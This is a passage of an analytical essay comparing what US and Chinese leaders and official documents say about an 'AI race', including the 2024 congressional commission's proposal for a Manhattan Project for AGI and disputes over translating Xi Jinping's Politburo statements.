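A leader may also want to slow AI down because he fears the technology itself. Amadori and colleagues call one such view the "extinction doctrine". Its adherents agree with the dominance doctrine about how powerful superintelligence will be, but they expect people to lose control of it. A leader who held that view would seek a halt even if he were winning, and an observer might wrongly conclude that he thought AI unimportant. In the table, "ahead" refers to the United States and "behind" to China.

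| Reading | Chip sales | Public money | Secrecy | Slowing down or sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders mean it | Ahead: no advanced chips for the rival at any price. Behind: an urgent effort to get or make them | Emergency sums for frontier models, at the expense of other programmes | Tight, as with nuclear weapons; no open release of the best models | Ahead: only after victory looks certain, or with strict inspections. Behind: a binding halt, or a sprint |
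| AI is important but not decisive | Ahead: sales for the right price. Behind: purchases when they suit domestic industry | Steady support, much of it for adoption | Ordinary commercial and military secrecy; open-weight models are acceptable | Cheap safety measures and shared tools; no large sacrifice |
| Race talk is useful | Whatever suits favoured companies or a current negotiation | Money for the interests that the talk serves | Little; publicity is the point | Friendly declarations; refusal when a limit would hurt those interests |
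| No settled belief | Rules that reverse as officials and pressures change | Uneven, with ministries at odds | Strict in some agencies and loose in others | Interest that rises after a scare and then fades |

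## What American presidents and official documents have claimed

In February 2019, Trump signed an executive order called *Maintaining American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*. He described continued leadership as "of paramount importance" to the country's economic and national security. American leaders have since used stronger words, largely replacing "leadership" with "dominance". Either word can have the strong sense or the weak one, so it helps to look at who is speaking, to whom, and what the speaker thinks the leading country would gain.

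### Biden's instructions to his agencies

On 24 October 2024, twelve days before the presidential election, Biden signed the *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*. He addressed it to the vice president, most of the cabinet and the heads of the intelligence agencies, and it had a classified annex on matters such as adversaries' use of AI. These officials had to act on what he wrote, so he had less reason to exaggerate than at a rally.

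Biden called AI an "era-defining technology" and recalled that American security agencies had pioneered radar, the Global Positioning System and nuclear propulsion to gain "a decisive edge". His examples count against the strong sense that his wording suggests, because rivals later built their own versions of all three. The Soviet Union had a nuclear-powered submarine within a few years of the first American one.

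He warned that a slow government would risk "losing ground to strategic competitors". Giving up the United States' technological edge, he wrote, would greatly harm national security, undermine foreign policy, and erode human rights and democratic norms around the world. These harms are serious, but a country could in principle recover from them. He also suggested that the United States could lose its lead, because competitors were working hard to catch up and might soon put more into research than American developers could match without government help.

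His forecast of the technology was cautious too. He expected AI to keep improving because of better algorithms, more efficient hardware, more investment by companies and more training data. He did not list AI that improves itself, which the dominance doctrine depends on. His orders were consistent with either belief. They included faster visas for foreign AI researchers, easier permits for data centres and their power supply, and a search for weak points in the supply chain.

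Biden also said he would measure success by the "preeminence" of American technology and, equally, by American leadership in building global norms and taking part in international institutions. Someone who expected the leading state to dominate permanently would have less need for norms written with other countries.

Daniel Castro of the Center for Data Innovation, a Washington think tank, read the document more dramatically, as a sign that the administration was serious about the threat of losing a global AI race (*National Security Reminds Policymakers What Is at Stake for the United States*, 2024). The public text that Biden signed makes the claim in its weak sense, and little in it reflects the fear of a sudden jump to AGI that Transformer attributes to key officials around him. The annex may express that fear, or the officials who held it may have lost the argument over the drafting.

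### Trump and Vance on dominance

On 23 January 2025, three days after revoking Biden's main order on AI, Trump signed *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*. It commits the United States "to sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" in order to promote human flourishing, economic competitiveness and national security, and gives officials 180 days to write a plan for doing so.

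"Dominance" is a stronger word than any in Biden's statement of his aims, but Trump did not define it. His order names no rival and does not explain what a dominant country could do that a leading one could not. Most of it concerns domestic policy, particularly removing Biden's rules and demanding AI free of "ideological bias". It is hard to infer a belief about the balance of power, in either sense, from the order.

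Trump's reaction to DeepSeek's R1 a few days later is more informative, because the news was awkward for him. He told House Republicans on 27 January that the Chinese model should be a "wake-up call" for American industry, but also that a cheaper way of building AI was good because Americans would not have to spend as much. He sounded as if he were talking about commercial competition. If he had believed that a lead of a few months could settle the contest for good, he would have had trouble seeing a benefit in a rival's sudden arrival near the frontier.

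Vice President J. D. Vance gave the administration's first long speech on AI at a summit in Paris on 11 February 2025. He told an audience of heads of government, officials and company executives, many of them European, that the United States led in AI and intended to keep its lead. He said the future of AI would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety" but by building power plants and chip factories.

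In his Paris speech, Vance promoted American AI as the gold standard that other countries should adopt, and he wanted European governments to loosen their rules on American technology companies. He warned them against cheap, subsidised technology from authoritarian states, which he said would tie a country to a master bent on seizing its information infrastructure. He compared AI to the steam engine, a comparison that China's top economic planning body has also used. Britain grew rich and powerful by leading the world in steam, until other countries industrialised too. The speech fits the weak sense, since someone with no opinion on AGI could have made the same case for American technology.

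Three months later, Vance said something closer to the strong sense. In an interview, *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat asked him whether the American government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he did not know, and asked whether Americans would find themselves "all enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I." if the United States paused and China did not.

This remark deserves more weight than most because Vance was answering an unwelcome question at length, admitted that he was unsure, and had a specific reason for doubting that a pause would work. If he meant "enslaved" literally, he was describing a Chinese lead that Americans could not undo. But "mediated" suggests a milder reading, in which Americans come to depend on Chinese systems for information and services, much as he had warned Europeans in Paris. Putin expressed the same worry about foreign platforms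 in later speeches. On either reading, Vance gave the rivalry with China as a reason to keep going when the technology seemed dangerous, an argument that appeared in neither the January order nor the Paris speech.

### The AI Action Plan's argument

*Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan*, which Trump had ordered in January, appeared on 23 July 2025. Three officials signed its introduction: Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser; David Sacks, then the AI "czar"; and Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, who was also acting national security adviser. They wrote for federal agencies, but also for companies and foreign governments.

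The introduction to America's AI Action Plan says the United States is in a race for global dominance in AI. It argues that whoever has "the largest AI ecosystem" will "set global AI standards and reap broad economic and military benefits", so the United States must win, as it won the space race.

This argument starts with the size of a country's ecosystem, meaning the chips, models, software and services its companies supply and the people and firms that build on them. A large ecosystem gives a country influence over technical standards, because developers everywhere write for the systems that most customers have. That influence then brings profits and, less directly, military advantage. The argument doesn't require any model to be far ahead of the others, and it doesn't involve AGI or superintelligence.

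A lead of this kind can reinforce itself. *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024), a report by the congressional advisory body USCC, describes this effect at the chipmaker Nvidia. Programmers use Nvidia's processors through the company's own software, CUDA. As companies buy more of these processors, more programmers learn CUDA, which makes it harder for their employers to buy anyone else's. Rivals can still challenge a commercial lock-in. The report also describes how the Chinese company Huawei is building its own chips and its own substitute for CUDA.

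The ecosystem test can also show China ahead. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026) reports that by March 2026 developers had built more than 100,000 derivatives of the Qwen models from the Chinese company Alibaba, the largest such family on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. In January 2026 the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 matched OpenAI's GPT-5.2 on one composite index of ability, at about a quarter of the price. Luong warns that the United States could keep a narrow lead in capability and still lose the competition for users, and with it the power to set standards. That loss should concern anyone who accepts the plan's argument, though a follower of the dominance doctrine would care mainly about the lead in capability.

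Much of the plan follows from this commercial logic. It tells agencies to export complete packages of American hardware, models and software to any country willing to join an American AI alliance, for fear that buyers would otherwise turn to rivals. It also identifies slow adoption by large organisations as a main obstacle to benefiting from AI, the kind of diffusion argument that many observers attribute to Beijing. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, summarises the thesis in *Exporting American AI to Create Jobs, Grow Our Economy, and Beat China*: "The country with the largest ecosystem will win."

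The plan also calls for denying adversaries advanced computing power, and Trump wrote in a preface that the country must achieve "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". On their own, those words come about as close to the strong sense as an official text does. But he applied them to technology in general, and he did not argue that dominance, once achieved, would last.

The United States won the space race in 1969 by landing men on the Moon. The Soviet Union lost prestige, but it kept its nuclear arsenal and its empire and remained a superpower for another two decades. If the comparison with the space race was meant seriously, it implies that a country could lose the AI race and remain a superpower.

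### Trump on the size of the lead

Trump has described the American lead in AI as both large and fragile, two claims that seem at odds. At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, he told business leaders that the United States was leading China in AI "by a lot". In November 2025, when he wanted Congress to stop the states from passing their own AI laws, he wrote on social media that without a single federal standard "China will easily catch us in the AI race".

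Both claims suited their occasions. In Davos, Trump was presenting a strong economy to investors, and in November he was trying to frighten legislators into acting. Together, the claims describe a large lead that state regulations could easily destroy, which is not lasting dominance. Someone who believed in the dominance doctrine could hold both by thinking that the race is open today but that the winner's lead will become permanent when AI begins to improve itself. Trump did not make that argument on either occasion.

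Trump used the same reasoning in a December 2025 executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws. The order describes the country as being in the earliest days of a technological revolution and in a race with adversaries "for supremacy within it", and concludes that companies must be free of cumbersome regulation. It does not specify what happens to the country that comes second. His slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" suggests that this country loses more broadly, but does not explain how.

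In September 2026, shortly before Xi's visit to Washington, Trump said that superintelligence, a word he was by then using for AI in general, would be a major subject of the talks. Business Today reported that he signalled no wish to slow development and regarded continued American leadership as critical to economic and national power. The reported view is consistent with believing either that AI leadership decides national power or that it is only one important factor. His unwillingness to slow development is stronger evidence for the first belief, but a president worried about investment and growth would also have been unwilling.

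### The commission's call for a Manhattan Project

The plainest American statement of the strong claim, that AI leadership decides national power, came from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), which is outside the executive branch. Congress created the commission in 2000 to monitor what trade with China means for national security. Its 12 commissioners send Congress a report each year, but neither Congress nor the president has to follow the commission's advice.

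The commission published its 2024 report on 19 November, two weeks after Trump's election. MeriTalk, a government technology news site, counted 32 recommendations. The first was that Congress should fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. The commission wanted Congress to let the executive branch sign multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data centre companies. It also wanted the defence secretary to give the project's supplies a "DX" rating, the highest priority under American defence procurement rules, which would require suppliers of goods such as chips and power equipment to fill the project's orders before their other orders.

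If leaders mean what they say about AI, we should expect measures like this one, which puts the largest models ahead of other military programmes. The commission's reasoning was also close to the strong sense. It argued that whichever country gains a lead in key technologies, particularly those with a first-mover advantage, will "tip the balance of power in its favor" and enjoy the economic benefits "far into the 21st century". It did not claim that the advantage would be permanent.

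Michael Kuiken, the commissioner who proposed the idea, told Axios (2025) that it was critical for the United States to be the first mover. His main point about the Manhattan Project was that, like the Apollo programme, it was a set of contracts with industry. When asked about the fear that people might lose control of AGI, he granted that there were risks along the way, and said he would rather the American government had the technology than the Chinese one. His answer covers which government should have AGI, but not the case in which nobody controls it.

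### The dispute over the evidence

Another commissioner, Jacob Helberg, told Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI", in a report carried by ThePrint. He added that countries which are first to exploit rapid technological change "can often cause shifts in the global balance of power". Helberg was then a senior adviser to the head of Palantir, a company that sells data and AI systems to the American military, so he had a stake in the issue. Trump later appointed him to a senior post in the State Department.

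The commission itself found that the United States led in advanced chips, total computing power and models, and that China was having "mixed success". It cited an estimate that Chinese companies were about five years behind in mass-producing the most advanced logic chips. Its evidence of Chinese determination was a series of plans and budgets, including the State Council's 2017 AI plan (issued two months after AlphaGo beat the top Chinese Go player), the "AI+" initiative of 2024, and up to $197.5 billion of state-led investment in semiconductors since 2014.

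Garrison Lovely objected on the day of publication. He had looked through the report's 793 pages, and wrote in Obsolete that the few mentions of AGI all appeared in the passages recommending that the United States race to build it. He found nothing to support Helberg's claim about China. Lovely acknowledged that he could not prove China was not rushing towards AGI, but asked why, if the commissioners had solid evidence, they had left it out of their report.

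Lovely also discussed the 2017 plan, which is usually cited as evidence of Chinese ambition, and its target of an AI industry worth 1 trillion yuan by 2030. He converted this to about $190 billion and compared it with a market forecast for 2030 of $155 billion for China and $224 billion for the United States. His conversion looks too high. At the exchange rate the commission used, 7.25 yuan to the dollar, the target is about $138 billion, which strengthens his point because it is below the forecast for China. A government that expected AGI to transform its economy would presumably have set a higher target. But the plan predates large language models and may show little about what Beijing wanted in 2024.

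Lovely's other complaints were about the commission's competence. The commission referred to "ChatGPT-3", a product that has never existed. It defined AGI as a system "as good as or better than" people across all cognitive domains, but also said it would "surpass the sharpest human minds at every task". The first description fits AGI and the second fits superintelligence, so the project's managers could not have known when they had finished. The version on the commission's website says "usurp" instead of "surpass".

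Gwern agreed with Lovely and passed on Steve Hsu's impression that nobody in China was racing. In the more probing part of his reply, he accepted the racers' premise and supposed that the United States builds AGI a year or two before China. Other countries would then know that it can be done and have every reason to copy or steal it before it is too late. He asked what the United States would do with its lead.

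Gwern considered four options for a United States that led China in AI: a vast hacking campaign against Chinese laboratories, a United Nations ban enforced with air strikes on the mainland, a licence sold to Beijing, or a year of rapid economic growth while China catches up. He thought that Washington would be unwilling to carry out the violent options and that the peaceful ones would not preserve the lead. He drew a lesson from the original Manhattan Project, whose leaders had justified it by the need to beat Hitler to the bomb. He argued that they should have asked what it was for once they could see that neither Germany nor Japan had a serious rival project, and that the bomb then ensured that the Soviet Union would want one.

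The answer in the dominance doctrine is that the leading state would force its rivals to shut down. Gwern argues that someone has to give that order. The commission proposed spending the money without saying who would give the order or when.

Later evidence is mixed. Jamestown has since assembled the kind of material that the commission left out, so the commission could have made a better case for Chinese interest in AGI. But the commission's own staff have moved towards Lovely's view of what China wants. Luong, who testified to the commission for its 2024 report and then joined its staff, writes that Beijing uses "general AI" to mean broadly capable systems that raise productivity in particular industries. She leaves open whether China chose this course or settled for it because it lacked chips. In *Testimony of Kyle I. Chan* (2026), Chan, of Brookings, told a House committee that achieving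 AGI is not the goal of Chinese policymakers.

Kuiken's interview suggests that evidence about China was never really the basis of the proposal. He had told his fellow commissioners to assume that China could surprise them at any time and not to rely on the intelligence agencies to warn them. That is a reasonable rule for a country that fears sudden defeat, but it means that no finding about China could count against the proposal, because a lack of evidence is what one would expect before a surprise.

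### Whether the commission repeated the call

The published key recommendations in USCC's *2025 Report to Congress* (2025) do not repeat the previous year's call for an AGI project. The report makes 28 recommendations, ten of them key. Nine of the ten concern export enforcement, medicines, biotechnology, the power grid, chips, quantum computing, space, scam centres and Taiwan. The tenth, on "advanced technology competition" between the United States and China, is in a classified annex, so the commissioners could have renewed the call there.

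The commission still argued this way in its recommendation on quantum computing, which uses the physics of very small particles to solve some problems that ordinary computers cannot, including breaking common codes. It wanted a national goal called "Quantum First" by 2030, and claimed that whoever leads in quantum computing "(and artificial intelligence)" will gain an "asymmetric and likely persistent advantage in intelligence and targeting". It also said it "presumes" China is racing to build a code-breaking quantum computer and is probably hiding its best work, which applies Kuiken's rule from the year before to a new technology. "Likely persistent" is close to the strong sense, but the commission claims this advantage for spying and targeting, not for world power as a whole, and mentions AI only in parentheses.

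The commission's proposals on AI had become more ordinary. It wanted the government to replace sales of the most advanced exportable chips with rental through the cloud. Customers would be checked, but they could include companies in China. The commission would have been unlikely to propose this if it were convinced that AGI would decide everything.

USCC's *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026), published on 18 November, includes chapters on China's handling of data and on its attempt to control every layer of AI technology. The commission made 30 recommendations. According to Radio Free Asia's *美国会对华年度报告出炉* (2026) ("Congressional annual report on China is out"), they include security assessments before Chinese open-weight models go into sensitive American uses. Exporters of advanced AI chips to China would also have to certify that the sales do not use up manufacturing capacity that Americans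 need. This would allow the sales to continue as long as American buyers come first. The article covers only some of the 30 recommendations and mentions no AGI programme.

Kuiken, by now the commission's vice chair, has also changed his priorities. In August 2026 he told Reuters that Congress should write a national data strategy, and called this "our most important recommendation". Guancha, a nationalist Chinese news site, relayed the interview in *刚访华不久，美国会机构就嚷嚷* (2026) ("Barely back from China, a US congressional body starts clamouring"). The commission argued that American companies had nearly exhausted the open internet as training material, while China was gathering data from factories, vehicles and robots that web crawlers can't reach. The commissioners still expect China to gain an advantage from AI, but they now expect it to come from years of industrial data rather than a single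 breakthrough.

### What winning would consist of

Gwern put his question to the commission, but presidents and cabinet members have also been vague about what the leading country would gain. The table lists what each of them said about this, and about whether the country behind could recover.

| Speaker and date | Audience | What the leading country gets | Can the other side recover? |
|---|---|---|---|
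| Biden, memorandum, October 2024 | Cabinet and agencies | A security edge and influence over global norms | Yes; the lead needs constant work |
| Trump, order, January 2025 | Agencies | "Dominance", undefined | No answer |
| Vance, Paris, February 2025 | Foreign leaders and executives | Industry, jobs and customers abroad | No answer |
| Vance, interview, May 2025 | Newspaper readers | If China leads, Americans "enslaved" to its AI | Apparently not |
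| Kratsios, Sacks and Rubio, Action Plan, July 2025 | Agencies, companies, allies | Global standards, economic and military benefits | No answer, though the Soviet Union recovered from the space race |
| Trump, posts and speeches, November 2025 to January 2026 | Legislators and investors | Victory, undefined | Yes; China could "easily" catch up |

The Trump administration differed sharply from Biden's on some points. Biden made safety testing part of leadership and wanted to write international rules with allies. Vance dismissed worry about safety in front of those same allies, and Trump's officials want allies chiefly as customers for American systems. The administration also put the word "race", which commentators such as Castro had already been using, in the title of its plan. Trump and his officials present regulation as a way to lose to China, whereas Biden thought good safeguards would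 help America stay ahead.

Policy changed less between the two presidents than their language did. Both wanted more data centres, more electricity, faster permits, the best chips, and quicker adoption of AI by the armed forces and intelligence agencies. Both feared being overtaken. The commission's Manhattan Project comparison was also used again, in a milder form. In November 2025 Trump launched the Genesis Mission, a programme to speed up scientific research with AI at the national laboratories, and compared its urgency to that of the Manhattan Project. Acquiring AGI is not among the programme's stated goals.

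None of these texts defines a point at which the United States would have won. Biden came closest to a measure with his two tests of technology and norms, but a country can never pass them for good. The Action Plan's test, having the largest ecosystem, is at least countable, but it has no end point either, because customers can leave. The leaders have been more definite about defeat. For Biden it meant worldwide damage to democratic norms, for Vance it meant subjection to Chinese systems, and for the Action Plan it meant allies buying from Beijing.

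## What Xi Jinping and Chinese plans have claimed

Xi almost never talks about AI in interviews, at rallies or on social media, where American politicians often contradict themselves. Outsiders know his views mainly from summaries that Xinhua, the state news agency, publishes after closed meetings, and from plans that the State Council, China's cabinet, sends to lower levels of government. Officials prepare these texts carefully and reuse the same phrases for years. The Chinese wording matters because most foreign readers see only English translations, which can make a stock phrase sound like a bid for world domination.

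### The 2017 plan and the meaning of "leading"

The State Council published its *New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan* on 20 July 2017, six weeks before Putin's open lesson. The aims in its opening paragraph include seizing a major strategic opportunity and building a "first-mover advantage" (先发优势) for China in AI.

China's 2017 New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan calls AI "a new focus of international competition" (国际竞争的新焦点). It says developed countries have made AI a major strategy for competitiveness and security, and are trying to take the leading role (主导权) in a new round of competition in science and technology. It also says China's security situation is becoming more complex, and concludes that China must plan for AI at the national level and keep the strategic initiative (战略主动).

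DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017), by four specialists on Chinese technology policy, uses "initiative" for two different Chinese terms. 主导 means to lead or dominate, while 主动 means to act of one's own accord instead of reacting to others, and its opposite is 被动, "passive". The drafters use the first for foreign countries' aims and the second for China's, which presents China as wanting to avoid being pushed around while foreign countries seek to dominate. Most governments describe their own aims more politely than their rivals', so the contrast doesn't prove much about motives. Still, the fear the drafters expressed was of losing freedom of action.

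China's 2017 New Generation AI Development Plan discusses other reasons for developing AI at about the same length as international competition. It describes AI as a "new engine" for an economy whose growth was slowing, and says it would help with an ageing population, hospitals and courts. It also says AI would let officials detect shifts in public mood early. The plan calls AI's role in keeping society stable 不可替代 ("irreplaceable"), a word it does not use for AI's role in international competition.

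The plan's targets come in three steps:

| Year | Standing against other countries | Core AI industry | Related industries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Overall technology and applications in step with the world's advanced level | Over 150 billion yuan | Over 1 trillion yuan |
| 2025 | Some technologies and applications at a world-leading level | Over 400 billion yuan | Over 5 trillion yuan |
| 2030 | Theory, technology and applications at a world-leading level overall | Over 1 trillion yuan | Over 10 trillion yuan |

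Foreign accounts often shorten the last step to a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030, but the Chinese wording is looser. 世界领先水平 means a "world-leading level", which more than one country can reach. 总体, "overall", leaves room for fields in which China still trails, and China Justice Observer (2017), a site on Chinese law, translates the goal as "generally be world-leading". By 2030 China is also meant to be 世界主要人工智能创新中心. DigiChina's translators chose "the world's primary AI innovation center", but "a major world centre of AI innovation" is also possible, because Chinese has no articles and 主要 can mean "major" as well as "main". Another passage sets the goal of 跻身世界前列, joining the world's front ranks, which implies that other countries would be there too.

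Other phrases are more competitive. The drafters wanted China to 占据人工智能科技制高点, "occupy the commanding heights" of AI technology, and one side usually holds high ground at another's expense. They seem to have wanted China to be first or among the first, and to have seen no need to choose between the two.

Even on the more ambitious reading, the 2017 plan falls short of the strong belief, because it does not describe anything that a leading country could do to the others. It also acknowledges that China was behind, with few major original results and large gaps in core algorithms and high-end chips, and then schedules China's rise to a world-leading level over 13 years. That schedule makes sense only if a country that trails can catch up. The American commission later based its argument for a Manhattan Project on first-mover advantage, but the Chinese plan was to build such an advantage from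 behind. Someone who thought that leads become permanent only once AI can improve itself could have written the same schedule in 2017, when that point looked distant, so the plan counts against the strong belief without ruling it out.

"Military-civil fusion", the sharing of technology between the armed forces and civilian industry, is one of the plan's six main tasks but gets only one paragraph, which calls for AI to support command decisions, war-gaming and defence equipment. The plan also favours open-source software, invites foreign AI companies to set up research centres in China and encourages Chinese ones to work with leading universities abroad. This openness would be odd if the plan treated AI as a weapon, but it is also a way for a trailing country to learn at little expense.

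### What Xi told the Politburo in 2018

The plan was a government document, but Xi himself addressed its subject at a Politburo study session on 31 October 2018. An anonymous contributor to ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology, describes how such sessions work. They last about two hours, and an academic usually lectures for most of that time. Party officials choose the lecturer and prepare the talk with him to fit Xi's priorities, sometimes through three rehearsals. Xi then speaks, and Xinhua publishes a summary. Paul Triolo, a specialist on Chinese technology policy, writes in DigiChina's *Forum* on the 2025 session that Xi uses these meetings to signal his preferences to industry and the bureaucracy.

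The summaries are therefore reliable evidence of what Xi wants officials to hear, but weaker evidence of what he privately expects, because he is giving instructions and his staff decide what to leave out. However, these officials, like the agencies that received Biden's memorandum, have to act on what they are told, so empty boasts are less useful than they would be at a rally.

In 2018 Xi called AI 战略性技术, "a strategic technology", with a strong 头雁 or "lead goose" effect. *人工智能的"头雁"效应* ("AI's 'lead goose' effect"), an article on the Chinese news site Huanqiu, explains that AI raises efficiency in factories, farms, hospitals and schools, much as the goose at the front of a flock breaks the wind for the others. The lead goose in Xi's metaphor is AI and the flock is other industries, rather than China and other countries.

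Xi also said that developing AI faster was "an important strategic handhold" for gaining the initiative in global competition in science and technology, according to the full summary in DigiChina's *Translation* (2018). The word for initiative was 主动权, from the same root as the term in the 2017 plan. He told scientists to charge into the "no man's land" (无人区) beyond the known frontier, and wanted China on the high ground in core technologies. He also said that AI was having a profound influence on the structure of international politics and economics. Nothing else in the two study sessions comes closer to a claim about the balance of power, but he did not say whom the new structure would favour or for how long.

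Two accounts written within a day of the session interpreted it differently. Bishop (2018), who writes the newsletter Sinocism, concluded that the party saw AI as the main technological battleground of the future, and that the winner would have "massive economic, social and military advantages". *Advance AI to spur economy, Xi urges* (Cao, 2018), a report for the official English-language newspaper China Daily, presented the session as about economic growth. The summary partly supports both. It includes talk of competition, but most of it concerns industry, public services and livelihoods. It refers to national security only once, as something to protect from AI's risks, and doesn't mention the armed forces. Bishop may well be right about what the leaders think, but he inferred the military advantage.

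### Six translations of one phrase

After ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, the Politburo mentioned AI in one sentence of the summary of its April 2023 meeting on the economy. Xi did not hold another study session on AI until 25 April 2025. The ChinaTalk contributor suspects that DeepSeek prompted it, because preparing a session takes about three months and DeepSeek's breakthrough came that January. If so, a Chinese success did more than an American one to bring AI to the Politburo's attention. Xi would probably have called a session sooner if he had thought that trailing in AI meant permanent subordination.

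The summary's eight-character phrase 占领先机、赢得优势 has become the main evidence for a strong Chinese belief that AI leadership decides national power. Xinhua published two English versions of it, in *Xi urges promoting healthy, orderly development of AI* (2025) on 27 April and *Xi urges promoting healthy and orderly development of AI* (2025) on 29 April. Two Washington research centres made their own translations, CSIS in its Interpret: China library (2025) and CSET in *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025). The Jamestown Foundation translated the phrase two different ways in one article.

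| Translator | English for 占领先机、赢得优势 |
|---|---|
| Xinhua, 27 April | gain a first-mover advantage and secure a competitive edge |
| Xinhua, 29 April | gain a head start and secure a competitive edge |
| CSIS | take the lead and gain an advantage |
| CSET | seize this critical moment and win superiority |
| Jamestown Foundation, usual version | seize the decisive opportunity and win the advantage |
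| Jamestown Foundation, later in the article | gaining the upper hand and securing an advantage |

The disagreement is mostly about 先机. 先 means "first" or "ahead of time", and 机 means an opportunity or a moment for action, so together they mean the opportunity that goes to whoever moves early. Chinese business writers often use the term for companies that enter a market before their competitors. 机 can also suggest a turning point, which may be why CSET's translator wrote "critical moment". But Chinese has an ordinary word for "decisive", 决定性, which the summary does not use. The State Council did use a related word, 决胜, in the 2017 plan, to describe the stage China had reached in building a "moderately prosperous society". 优势, the last word of Xi's phrase, is an everyday term for an advantage, which may be large or small and may not last.

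Jamestown writes that Xi urged the Politburo to seize the decisive opportunity, but in the Chinese that phrase states the purpose of an instruction. Xi said that to get ahead in AI, China must achieve breakthroughs in basic theory, methods and tools. He then asked for more basic research and for concentrated effort on high-end chips and basic software, and told his colleagues to face up to China's gaps (正视差距). He was explaining why China, which trailed, had to do the difficult research.

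"Head start" is probably the best of the six translations. Jamestown's wider argument, that Beijing wants AGI as well as diffusion, does not depend on the word "decisive". But that word came from the translator, so a reader who searches English translations for signs of the strong belief will find one that is not in the Chinese.

Translation can also make Xi sound more generous than he was. He said that AI could be 国际公共产品, an "international public good", which both of Xinhua's English versions translate as "global public good". He also offered to help the countries of the Global South, the poorer countries outside the Western alliances, to build up their abilities. The ChinaTalk contributor points out that "global" treats the world as a single whole, whereas "international" refers to dealings between states, in which some may be favoured over others. On a cynical reading, Xi was offering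 a good deal to countries that work with China. Like Putin's offer to share AI if Russia came first, this would bring influence while giving up little, so it is little evidence of whether Xi thinks AI is decisive.

Four days after the session, Xi visited a centre for companies that build large AI models. Shanghai Municipal Government's *Xi inspects Shanghai large-model incubator, underscoring China's AI ambitions* (2025) quotes him as saying that AI was "entering a phase of explosive growth". He spoke more excitedly in front of the more than 100 AI firms than in the summary for officials, but he still made no claim about what the leading country would win.

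### Electricity or nuclear weapons

The Economist's *Xi Jinping and China's plan to beat America in the AI race* (May 2025) reached a different conclusion from the same session. It reported that Xi had told his lieutenants to focus on everyday uses of AI: "more like electricity than nuclear weapons". The words are the magazine's, although the sentence reads as though Xi had made the comparison. Neither electricity nor nuclear weapons appears in the Chinese summary. China's top economic planning body has, however, compared AI to electricity.

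The gloss fairly describes what Xi asked for in several respects. The headline of the Chinese summary includes 突出应用导向, "highlight an application-oriented approach". Calls to meet practical needs also appeared in 2018, but they were much less prominent. Xi wanted companies to lead the innovation system and schools at every level to teach AI.

The comparison with electricity fits the rest of the summary less well. Xi called for a "new national system" (新型举国体制) to mobilise the country's resources, and for hardware and software that China could control by itself. He gave basic theory and core technology as much space as applications. He also said that AI brought risks the country had never faced before, and that it needed monitoring, early warning and an emergency response. It would be fairer to say that Xi wants to use AI as widely as electricity and fears depending on foreigners for it. Both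 positions are compatible with the weak sense. But a strong believer who knew he was behind would also be expected to fear that dependence, so the summary alone can't exclude the possibility that Xi is one.

The Economist had better evidence from other people, including the vice-premier in charge of the party's science effort, who said in January 2025 that China would not "engage in unrestrained international competition". Unlike ministry officials, he belonged to the leadership. But a senior official of a country that is behind in a race benefits from sounding relaxed about it, whatever he believes.

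### From "AI+" to the Five-Year Plan

In August 2025 the State Council issued its directive on the "AI+" campaign to spread AI through the economy. According to the passages Jamestown quotes, AI will reshape how people work and live, produce a "revolutionary leap" in the productive forces (生产力革命性跃迁) and deeply change the relations of production. In Marxist theory, the productive forces are a society's tools and labour, and the relations of production are the arrangements of ownership and work that grow up around them. Marx held that such changes bring new kinds of society, so this is close to the largest claim a communist government can make about a technology. The claim is about historical change, though, and does not imply that the first country to achieve it can keep others out.

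The State Council also changed what its targets measure. In 2017 they compared China with the world, while its AI+ targets concern AI use within China. Gong Ke, who heads an institute on AI strategy at Nankai University, said at the World Economic Forum in January 2026 that AI agents and smart devices are to reach a penetration rate of over 70% by 2027 and over 90% by 2030. Geopolitechs' *A Davos Discussion on China's "AI+" Policy* transcribes the panel. China could meet or miss these targets whether its models were better or worse than American ones.

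Gong told the same audience that the directive does not mention AGI or chips. He said the government understood the importance of both but had chosen to emphasise diffusion. He was talking to foreign investors, who like to hear that China is concentrating on useful products. But his claim about the wording is easy to check, and it is hard to reconcile with Jamestown's view that the directive made AGI a national benchmark.

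The Chinese term for AGI, 通用人工智能, is ambiguous because 通用 means "general-purpose" or "in common use". The Economist says that the term typically means AI with many applications, not a superhuman or self-improving system. Jamestown treats it as AGI and traces it back to the 2017 plan. The plan contains the term once, in a boxed list of research topics, as 数据驱动的通用人工智能数学模型与理论. Jamestown translates this as "data-driven general artificial intelligence mathematical models and theory", but 通用 could equally describe the models, making the topic general-purpose mathematical models for AI. One item in such a list is weak evidence of a national AGI goal. Later in the same article, Jamestown writes that policy in 2017 and 2018 stopped short of using the term.

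In its 2017 plan, the State Council also called for "hybrid-augmented intelligence", meaning systems in which people and machines work together. The learning and thinking of these systems would approach or exceed the level of human intelligence (接近或超过人类智能水平). The State Council was thus already interested in abilities beyond the human level, but in systems that kept a person involved.

It gradually became harder to read 通用人工智能 as meaning only systems like ChatGPT. In April 2023, five months after ChatGPT's release, the Politburo told officials to attach importance to developing 通用人工智能 and to guard against risks. The term could then have meant systems like ChatGPT or something beyond them. In March 2026 it appeared in the 15th Five-Year Plan, the party and government's main programme for 2026 to 2030. The plan encouraged work on AI that handles images and sound as well as text, on agents, on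 AI in robots and on groups of cooperating systems. It then called on the country to "explore pathways toward the development of" 通用人工智能.

Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab argues in *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* that 通用人工智能 in the Five-Year Plan must mean AGI. Qian accepts that the looser translation, AI with many uses, was safe for 2017, but notes that the plan's next sentence is about developing general-purpose large models (通用大模型) alongside models for particular industries. If 通用人工智能 also meant AI with many uses, the drafters would have asked the country to explore a path to something it already had. This is a good argument, and it answers the Economist's point, which was made ten months before the plan.

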